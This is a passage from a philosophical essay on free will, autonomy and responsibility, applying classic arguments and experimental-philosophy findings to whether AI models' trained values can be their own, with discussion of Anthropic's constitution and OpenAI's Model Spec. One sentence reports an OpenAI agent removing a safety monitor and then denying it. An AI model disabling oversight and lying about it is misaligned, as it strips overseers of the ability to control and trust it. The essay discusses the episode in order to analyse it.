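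Pereboom's conclusion also concerns only whether anyone deserves blame, and he doesn't deny that people deliberate and reconsider what they want. So even if his argument is sound, it doesn't show that Plum or a machine lacks reflective autonomy.

### Whether the past matters

Some compatibilists think that only an agent's present structure matters. Harry Frankfurt held that if a person wholeheartedly identifies with her desires, it makes no difference how she came to have them. Michael McKenna defended a similar answer to Pereboom in 2008 by going through the four cases in reverse. He starts with the ordinary Plum, whom most people would hold responsible, and asks at each step what Plum has lost. If the neuroscientists really leave all his abilities intact, it is no longer obvious that he lacks responsibility even in the first case. This is a good reply because Pereboom's Plum isn't supposed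 to be a puppet, even though remote control makes us picture one.

The structural view has more trouble with another of Mele's stories, from 1995. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, having thought about her life, she values philosophy above everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth a copy of Ann's values overnight. In the morning Beth reflects on her new values and fully approves of them. A structural compatibilist has to say that Beth now governs herself just as much as Ann does. Mele thinks she doesn't, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to judge what to value.

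If what went wrong in Beth's case is that the dean bypassed her judgment, training a new model differs from retraining an existing one. Beth already had values and could assess them before the dean interfered. A network that starts with random numbers has no judgment to bypass, so in this respect its first training is more like a baby's early upbringing. Retraining a model that could already assess its values would be closer to what happened to Beth.

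### A process of the agent's own

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a detailed view in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, on which responsibility depends partly on the agent's history. They think responsibility requires "guidance control", which an agent can have even if it could not have done otherwise, like Frankfurt's Jones. An agent has guidance control if the process that produces the action is the agent's own and responds moderately well to reasons. They call this process a "mechanism", but they mean something like ordinary deliberation, not an arrangement of parts.

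To be moderately responsive, the process must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, and some of them must be moral reasons. A man who would cancel a ferry trip if the ticket cost £100, but not if it cost £200, doesn't understand cost as a reason. The process must also be able to act on the reasons it recognises, though Fischer and Ravizza require only that it would do so in at least one possible situation.

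A process becomes the agent's own when the agent takes responsibility for it. A child learns, partly from other people's praise and anger, that her choices affect the world and that others can fairly blame her for some of them. Fischer and Ravizza add that this view of herself must be appropriately based on her evidence. Without this requirement, a neuroscientist could make a process the agent's own by implanting the view along with everything else.

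In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, Battaglia (2026) argues that no machine can properly satisfy either condition, however advanced it becomes. She thinks both conditions require taking part in relationships in which people demand reasons from one another and answer for what they do. She draws on Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who asserts something commits to justifying it, and on Stephen Darwall, who thinks moral obligations arise from demands people make on one another as equals. She says a machine produces outputs but makes no commitments and recognises nobody as an equal.

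This describes weapons, Battaglia's main concern, very well, since a missile that chose its own target can't answer for hitting a school. It is much weaker as a claim about all possible machines. A language-model agent that drops a plan because a user objects seems to respond to a reason. Battaglia calls machine ethics without real reason-giving "simulated morality", but she offers no test to distinguish simulated responsiveness from real responsiveness.

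Ownership is the harder condition for present systems to meet. A child learns from blame partly because she remembers it and has to go on living with the people who blamed her. A model without a memory may apologise to one user and not remember the apology in its next conversation. But engineers can give a model a memory, so this limitation comes from how companies run some models and doesn't support Battaglia's "no matter how advanced" claim.

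### Whose goal it is

Another argument concerns where a system's goals come from. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa imagines an app that monitors its users' mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and when it is unsure, it overestimates the danger and recommends a helpline. The app can set its own sub-goals, but its designers chose the overall goal of getting people to seek help. Popa therefore grants the app minimal agency but attributes the overall goal to its designers. She would say the same of artificial organisms that could reproduce, because researchers might have made them that way just to avoid building each generation from scratch.

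Popa is mainly interested in responsibility, and her practical advice is sensible. If the app decides too early that a patient has recovered and the patient relapses, we should ask what the designers wanted the app to do and how well they tested it, as well as how it reached its conclusion.

Something can be made for one purpose and have different goals of its own. Parents might have a second child because their first needs a bone-marrow donor. That explains why the second child exists, but it doesn't give her the goal of donating marrow. Popa could reply that the parents didn't train her to want to donate, whereas designers do shape a system's behaviour to suit their purpose. That is fair, but it makes the designers' control over the system matter more than their purpose in building it.

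Designers' control over the systems they train is imperfect. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, which the company didn't want. But doing something the designers didn't want isn't enough to count as self-government, since a clock that runs fast does that too.

Control by someone else doesn't always take away self-control. Wheeler reports Daniel Dennett's point that one can sometimes control a self-controlling agent by arranging its circumstances so that its own mechanisms lead it to act predictably. For example, a shopkeeper who halves the price of umbrellas on a wet morning can predict that many passers-by will buy one. They still decide for themselves, because the lower price influences them by giving them a reason to buy. A user who shows a model new evidence influences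 it in much the same way. Plum's neuroscientists don't influence him this way when they operate on his brain by remote control.

Dennett's point rebuts the claim that outside control always rules out autonomy. It doesn't settle whether training does, since training changes the mechanisms that make decisions. The shopkeeper relies on her customers' existing wish to stay dry, but a developer can create the wishes that a machine acts on.

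### Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Two AI companies have published documents that differ on whose values a model should act on. Anthropic's constitution describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, and the company also uses it to train them. Fortune (2026) reports that during training the model uses the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own answers. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude also uses the document to write training data.

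Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and they explain the rules they do give because they want Claude to "understand and ideally agree with the reasoning". They hope that Claude's choices can be its own even though Anthropic trained it. They point out that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and that Claude might at least have the freedom of acting on coherent, rational attitudes that it endorses. This is close to Frankfurt's view that autonomy depends on the present structure of an agent's attitudes.

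OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". The other values are minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the Spec as rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character. He quotes an example in which a user is about to send an angry email. The model can suggest that she might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she would decide on reflection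 as a decision she has already made.

OpenAI gave a reason for this approach in March, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The document says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. It argues that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on what was good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This assumes that moral judgments trained into a model would still be OpenAI's. Anthropic hopes that such judgments could become the model's own, so the two companies disagree about whose judgments they would be as well as about safety.

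In practice the documents are closer than this suggests. Askell and colleagues want Claude, for now, to put human oversight above its other ethical principles. Claude shouldn't undermine that oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning, because imperfect training may have given it bad values. Mowshowitz reports that the Spec requires the model to support correction and shutdown, and to flag any disagreement with people's decisions.

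Accepting correction is compatible with self-government. A woman who has manic episodes may ask her sister to take away her bank card whenever signs of one appear, even if she protests at the time. She governs herself by making this arrangement, because she knows when her judgment is likely to fail. Askell and colleagues argue similarly that a good person in Claude's position would accept human oversight. But the woman learned from experience that she needed the arrangement, whereas Anthropic trained Claude to accept oversight.

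### Whether trained endorsement counts

Researchers at Anthropic gave four Claude models the full text of the constitution and asked each of them 25 times whether it endorsed the document, what it would change and which provision was weakest. The experiment appeared in the system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview and is described on a web page also titled *Claude's Constitution*. Mythos Preview endorsed the document in the opening sentence of every response. Claude Opus 4.6 also endorsed it consistently, but only after working through tensions in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48 per cent of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16 per cent. In one response, a model wrote that the values "feel like mine rather than like a costume I'm wearing".

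The page notes a "circularity problem". In the same way, if a school rewards pupils for saying that they love the rules, surveying them won't reveal whether they do. Askell and colleagues accept that training shapes Claude's endorsement, and they don't regard that endorsement as strong evidence that they chose the right values. The lower figures for Sonnet and Haiku show that not every Claude model simply says yes, but they don't show whether Mythos Preview understood the document better or had just learned the expected answer more thoroughly.

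Trained endorsement can still count if the training produced an ability to reach a verdict rather than a fixed verdict. For example, two pupils might both think that their country's constitution is just. One recited this every morning until she believed it. The other studied history and law, learned how to argue, and came to the same conclusion. Their schools caused both beliefs, but only the second pupil would have objected if the constitution had permitted slavery. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement about evidence suggests the same distinction.

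Researchers could test whether a model's approval of its values makes them its own. They could insert a bad provision into the constitution, perhaps that Claude should flatter the customers who pay most, and see whether the model objects. They could also train two copies of a model on constitutions with conflicting values. If each copy approved of whatever it had trained on and no argument could change its mind, its approval wouldn't make the values its own. The case that the values were their own would be much stronger if both copies noticed similar faults and gave good reasons for revising them. Asking a model which provision is weakest is a start, but it could learn to offer a harmless criticism.

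Even a model that passed these tests would judge its values by standards it got from training. Gary Watson raised this regress as an objection to Frankfurt, and it applies to people as well.

Involving Claude models in writing the constitution might support self-government a little. The title page lists "several Claude models" among its authors. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic should promise to consult the latest Claude Opus model about every change and to say publicly when it overrides the model's view. Claude would then have some say in revising its own standards, though Anthropic would already have shaped the judgment Claude used to revise them.

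### How upbringing differs from training

Parents also choose values for their children and reward them for behaving accordingly, long before the children can object. Unlike Diana, neither parents nor developers can predict the results very well. Askell and colleagues warn that training a model on even a narrow rule can have broad effects. For example, a model that learned to always recommend professional help, even when this wasn't in the user's interest, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs.

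A child also has a temperament that her parents didn't choose, and she encounters views that contradict theirs through friends, teachers and books. She can use both to judge her parents' values. A language model learns from a huge variety of human writing, which may contain more rival views than any child encounters. But its developers then decide which of these views to reinforce, and unlike parents, they can train many versions and discard any that draw conclusions they dislike.

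Most of these are differences of degree. The closest to a difference in kind is that parents lose their power over their children. A woman of forty can give up her parents' religion, and they can't restore her faith overnight by adjusting her brain. But Anthropic can retrain Claude, and the constitution asks Claude not to undermine legitimate attempts to correct it. This limits how far Claude can govern its own future. It doesn't show that Claude's present values aren't its own, just as the dean's power to replace Beth's original values didn't make them any less hers.

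That limit comes from the power Anthropic still has over Claude, not from Anthropic having designed it. If a government could rewrite a citizen's values whenever it liked, she would be in a similar position, even though nobody had designed her.

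## How people judge agents that are described as mechanisms

Pereboom and Mele both start from verdicts they expect readers to share, such as that Plum isn't responsible for a killing when neuroscientists control his brain. Over the past two decades, experimental philosophers have checked verdicts like these by asking people with little or no training in philosophy about short stories. Some experiments test whether people stop thinking that someone acts freely once a scientist describes that person as a mechanism.

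### Two descriptions of the Ertans

In 2007 Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran ran an experiment of this kind with 1,124 undergraduates. *Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (Cova and Kitano, 2014) reports that it replicated the result of a much smaller study. *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* (Nahmias, 2006) describes the smaller study in detail.

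Nahmias asked students to imagine a planet called Erta, whose inhabitants look and behave much as we do but have far better science. One group read that Ertan neuroscientists had traced all the Ertans' decisions and actions to "the particular chemical reactions and neurological processes occurring in their brain", and those processes to their genes and physical environment. The other group read that Ertan psychologists had traced all the Ertans' decisions and actions to "the particular thoughts, desires, and plans they have at the time", and those to their genes and upbringing. In both stories, earlier events completely cause later ones.

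Eighteen per cent of the students who read about brains (4 of 22) said that Ertans can act of their own free will, compared with 72 per cent of those who read about thoughts (18 of 25). Nineteen per cent of the students who read about brains (4 of 21) said that Ertans deserve credit or blame, compared with 77 per cent of those who read about thoughts (17 of 22).

The groups were tiny, but the gap is more than 50 percentage points, and it appeared again in the larger sample. The exact figures deserve caution for two reasons. The stories differ slightly in a way unrelated to brains, since "upbringing" sounds more personal than "physical environment". Nahmias also counted only students who passed a comprehension check. About a third of those who read about brains failed it, and three-quarters of these said that the Ertans acted freely, often because they thought brain chemistry couldn't explain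 everything that beings like us do. It was reasonable to leave out the students who failed, because they had rejected the premise, but counting them would have raised the 18 per cent to about 37.

### Whether determinism or mechanism lowers the figure

Determinism is present in both stories, so it can't explain the difference by itself. In earlier studies, Nahmias and other colleagues had found that most people ascribe free will even in worlds that are plainly deterministic. In one of those earlier stories, a supercomputer uses the laws of nature to work out, twenty years before Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank at a certain time, and he does. In another, a universe restarts repeatedly from the same conditions, and each time Jill decides to steal the same necklace.

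Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got a very different result in 2007. They described a Universe A in which everything that happens is completely caused by what happened before, so each decision has to happen as it does, given the past. They asked some people whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible. They asked others about Bill, who lives there and burns down his house with his family inside so that he can be with his secretary.

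| What participants read | Acts of own free will | Responsible, or deserves credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Brain processes cause all that Ertans do | 18% | 19% |
| Thoughts and plans cause all that Ertans do | 72% | 77% |
| Jeremy robs a bank, as a computer predicted | 76% | 83% |
| Jill steals in a universe that repeats exactly | 66% | 77% |
| Bill murders his family in Universe A | – | 72% |
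| Universe A, with nobody in particular | – | 14% |

Bill and the people in the last row live in the same universe, so something other than determinism must explain why participants judge them differently. Nichols and Knobe suggested that horror at the murder distorts people's judgment, but later studies have given this explanation little support. Cova and Kitano report that other researchers twice failed to reproduce a key part of the evidence. Cova and other colleagues also gave the stories of Bill and Jeremy to 12 patients whose dementia had dulled their emotions, and most of the patients still held the two men responsible.

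Describing people in terms of their brains doesn't always make others judge them less free or responsible. In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson report that most people they asked did not think a brain scanner that could predict decisions perfectly would rule out free will. In 2009 Felipe De Brigard and colleagues told students about Dennis, who punches a passing jogger because an illness makes him uncontrollably aggressive. The students rated his responsibility at 3.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the story called the illness "psychological" or "neurological". Cova and Kitano reply that the illness isn't one of Dennis's reasons under either name. If they are right, people's judgments depend on whether a description allows for the person's reasons, and not much on whether it uses the word "neurological".

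### Bypassing

Nahmias's explanation is that the story about brains makes people think that the Ertans' thoughts have no effect on what they do. He calls this "bypassing". A person's mental states are bypassed if she would have done the same thing whatever she had thought, wanted or tried to do, which is what Malcolm said of the man on the ladder. Determinism doesn't imply bypassing, as Goldman showed in his reply to Malcolm.

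Nahmias and Dylan Murray tested the idea on 249 people, who read about either Universe A or the repeating universe, with or without a particular person in the story. People who denied free will and responsibility were far more likely to think that mental states were bypassed. More people thought so after reading about Universe A than about the repeating universe, and after reading stories without a particular person than stories with one. This would explain why Bill seems more responsible than people in Universe A in general.

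*Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (Murray and Nahmias, 2012) developed the case further. Participants rated on a six-point scale how far they agreed that in the universe described to them "a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing". They also rated the same claim about what a person wants and about what a person believes, and a fourth statement, that "a person has no control over what they do". The more strongly people agreed with these statements, the less they ascribed freedom and responsibility, with a correlation of −0.73. Murray and Nahmias concluded that many apparent incompatibilists have misunderstood determinism.

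### Whether the answers express a mistake or a conviction

A correlation doesn't show which judgment comes first. Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, suggest that people may first judge that nobody in Universe A is free, and then infer that nobody's decisions have any effect there. Murray and Nahmias later checked this order against their own data, and it fitted as well as the order they had proposed.

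Rose and Nichols therefore ran a new study in which 60 people read about Universe A and about a Universe B where human decisions are the one exception to complete causation. Some then answered the questions about A and the others about B. A computer search for the causal model that best fitted the answers selected the order Rose and Nichols had proposed, in which the universe affects how much freedom people ascribe, and this affects their answers on bypassing. Once the model included ascribed freedom, knowing which universe people had answered about didn't improve its predictions of their answers on bypassing.

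This is suggestive, but 60 people is a small sample for choosing between causal models. The method also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both sets of answers, which may be false. For example, someone who pictures the inhabitants of Universe A as puppets would probably deny both that they are free and that their wishes matter, without inferring either from the other.

The critics can make a simpler argument from the wording. An incompatibilist who understands determinism might agree that a determined person "has no control", because that is roughly what incompatibilists believe. She might even agree that decisions have "no effect", meaning that they add nothing the past had not already settled. Neither answer would show that she had misunderstood the story.

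In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) thinks people's answers show that they really do hold an extreme view, on which almost nothing like normal human agency could exist in a deterministic universe. For example, they say that someone there could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist it. He sees no reason to keep rewriting the stories until people give answers that philosophers find more sensible.

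Knobe may well be right about what people think, but they could still be mistaken. Someone convinced that a woman whose actions are determined would buy the ice cream whatever she wanted has drawn Malcolm's conclusion, and Goldman's reply applies to that person too. The order of the judgments matters more. If people deny freedom because they think that wishes have no effect, correcting them should change their verdict, but it may not if they deny freedom first, as Rose and Nichols argue.

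In a comment on Knobe's essay, Sam Murray concludes that people don't have a concept of determinism. He describes an experiment in which a fair number of participants agreed that a person would do something "no matter what", and also that he might have chosen not to do it even if everything beforehand had been exactly the same. Knobe replies that people have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, and just spend less time worrying about them.

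Compatibilist answers may also be unreliable. Five studies in *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions* (2015) showed that people can generally tell determinism from fatalism, the view that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. Yet many participants judged that even a person fated to act was free. If they would call anyone free under any description, their verdict on Jeremy is weak evidence that they find free will compatible with determinism.

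### What remains after the misreading is corrected

In experiments reported in *Freedom and Chance*, Carstensen (2021) compared people who think that the mind is a separate substance from the body (dualists) with people who think that everything is physical (physicalists). The two groups seemed to have different ideas of free will, but the difference came from how they understood determinism. Physicalist beliefs made people more likely to misread it as saying that mental states have no effects. After Carstensen corrected for this, the difference disappeared, and both groups still thought that free will is incompatible with determinism. A 2025 article by Carstensen and colleagues states this agreement in its title.

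Nahmias seems to be right that people misread determinism, but the misreading doesn't explain all of their incompatibilism. Carstensen also found that people think free will is compatible with chance. So they are troubled by having only one possible future, and a mechanism with some randomness in it might not trouble them at all. Nahmias instead predicts that if a story explains decisions entirely by brain processes, people will deny free will just as often when those processes involve chance as when they don't. Giving one version of the story to each of two groups would be a good way to test mechanism separately from determinism.

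List cites the 2025 article as evidence that common sense requires a free agent to have alternatives. Another survey suggests that this requirement may be less demanding than it sounds. In 2004, Nahmias and colleagues asked 96 people what they mean when they think "I could have chosen otherwise" after a hard decision. Thirty-five per cent meant that they could have done so with everything exactly the same, while 62 per cent meant that they could have only if something had been different, such as what came to mind as they deliberated. Both a person whose choices are determined and McCarthy's chess program could have alternatives in the second sense.

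### Judgments about machines

People tend not to make the bypassing judgment about computers. Rose and Nichols describe an experiment in which Knobe asked participants to imagine computers in a deterministic universe. Participants tended to reject the claim that the computers' programs and data would have no effect on what the computers did. They also thought that emotions would still affect facial expressions in that universe. In research by other philosophers, participants said that a volcano's eruption would still depend on the physical processes before it. If people had misread "completely caused" as "bound to happen regardless", they should have given the same answer about volcanoes and computers as about people.

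Knobe infers that people think human action works in a radically different way from a computer. Nahmias found some reason to doubt this when he asked 99 students whether events would repeat if the universe started again from the same conditions. For a lightning strike, 42 said yes, and for a woman's decision to order vanilla ice cream or to steal a necklace, 36 said yes. Only 9 students thought that the lightning would repeat but the human choices would not, so most of the 99 didn't treat people as the one exception to physical law, at least when answering this question.

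Knobe's result is also limited evidence about agency in machines, because he asked about programs and data. Hardly anyone would deny that the bank's loan program gives its verdict because of its weights. A more informative question would be whether a computer's goals or decisions would affect what it did. If people said that its data would matter but its goals would not, then mental words such as "goals" would be prompting the bypassing answers.

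List reports that research by Astobiza (2024) suggests the public broadly doesn't believe AI has free will. This doesn't show that knowing about the mechanism causes people to reject the idea. Someone might deny that a chatbot has free will because it has no body, a company controls it, or she has heard that it only predicts the next word.

An experiment modelled on the Ertan stories could isolate the last of these reasons. Researchers could describe the same software agent to one group by its plans and to a second group by the numbers it multiplies. A third group could read about the numbers and also learn how patterns among them make up the plans, as in the Sokoban network. If only the second group ascribed less agency to the software, the cause would be that their description left out the plans, since the third group would also know about the mechanism.

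Results like these could matter in practice. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen predicted in 2004 that neuroscience would lead people to give up retributive punishment. Surveys are the right kind of evidence for this prediction because it concerns what people will come to believe. Surveys can also test a philosopher's claim that common sense supports his view, and they can show when people reach a verdict by wrongly inferring "it would have happened whatever she decided" from "a mechanism caused it".

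Whether a machine is an agent depends on what is inside it. ELIZA and the Sokoban network would work the same way even if people changed their minds about them. People's judgments therefore can't show whether a machine is an agent, and neither can the majority support for compatibilism among professional philosophers.
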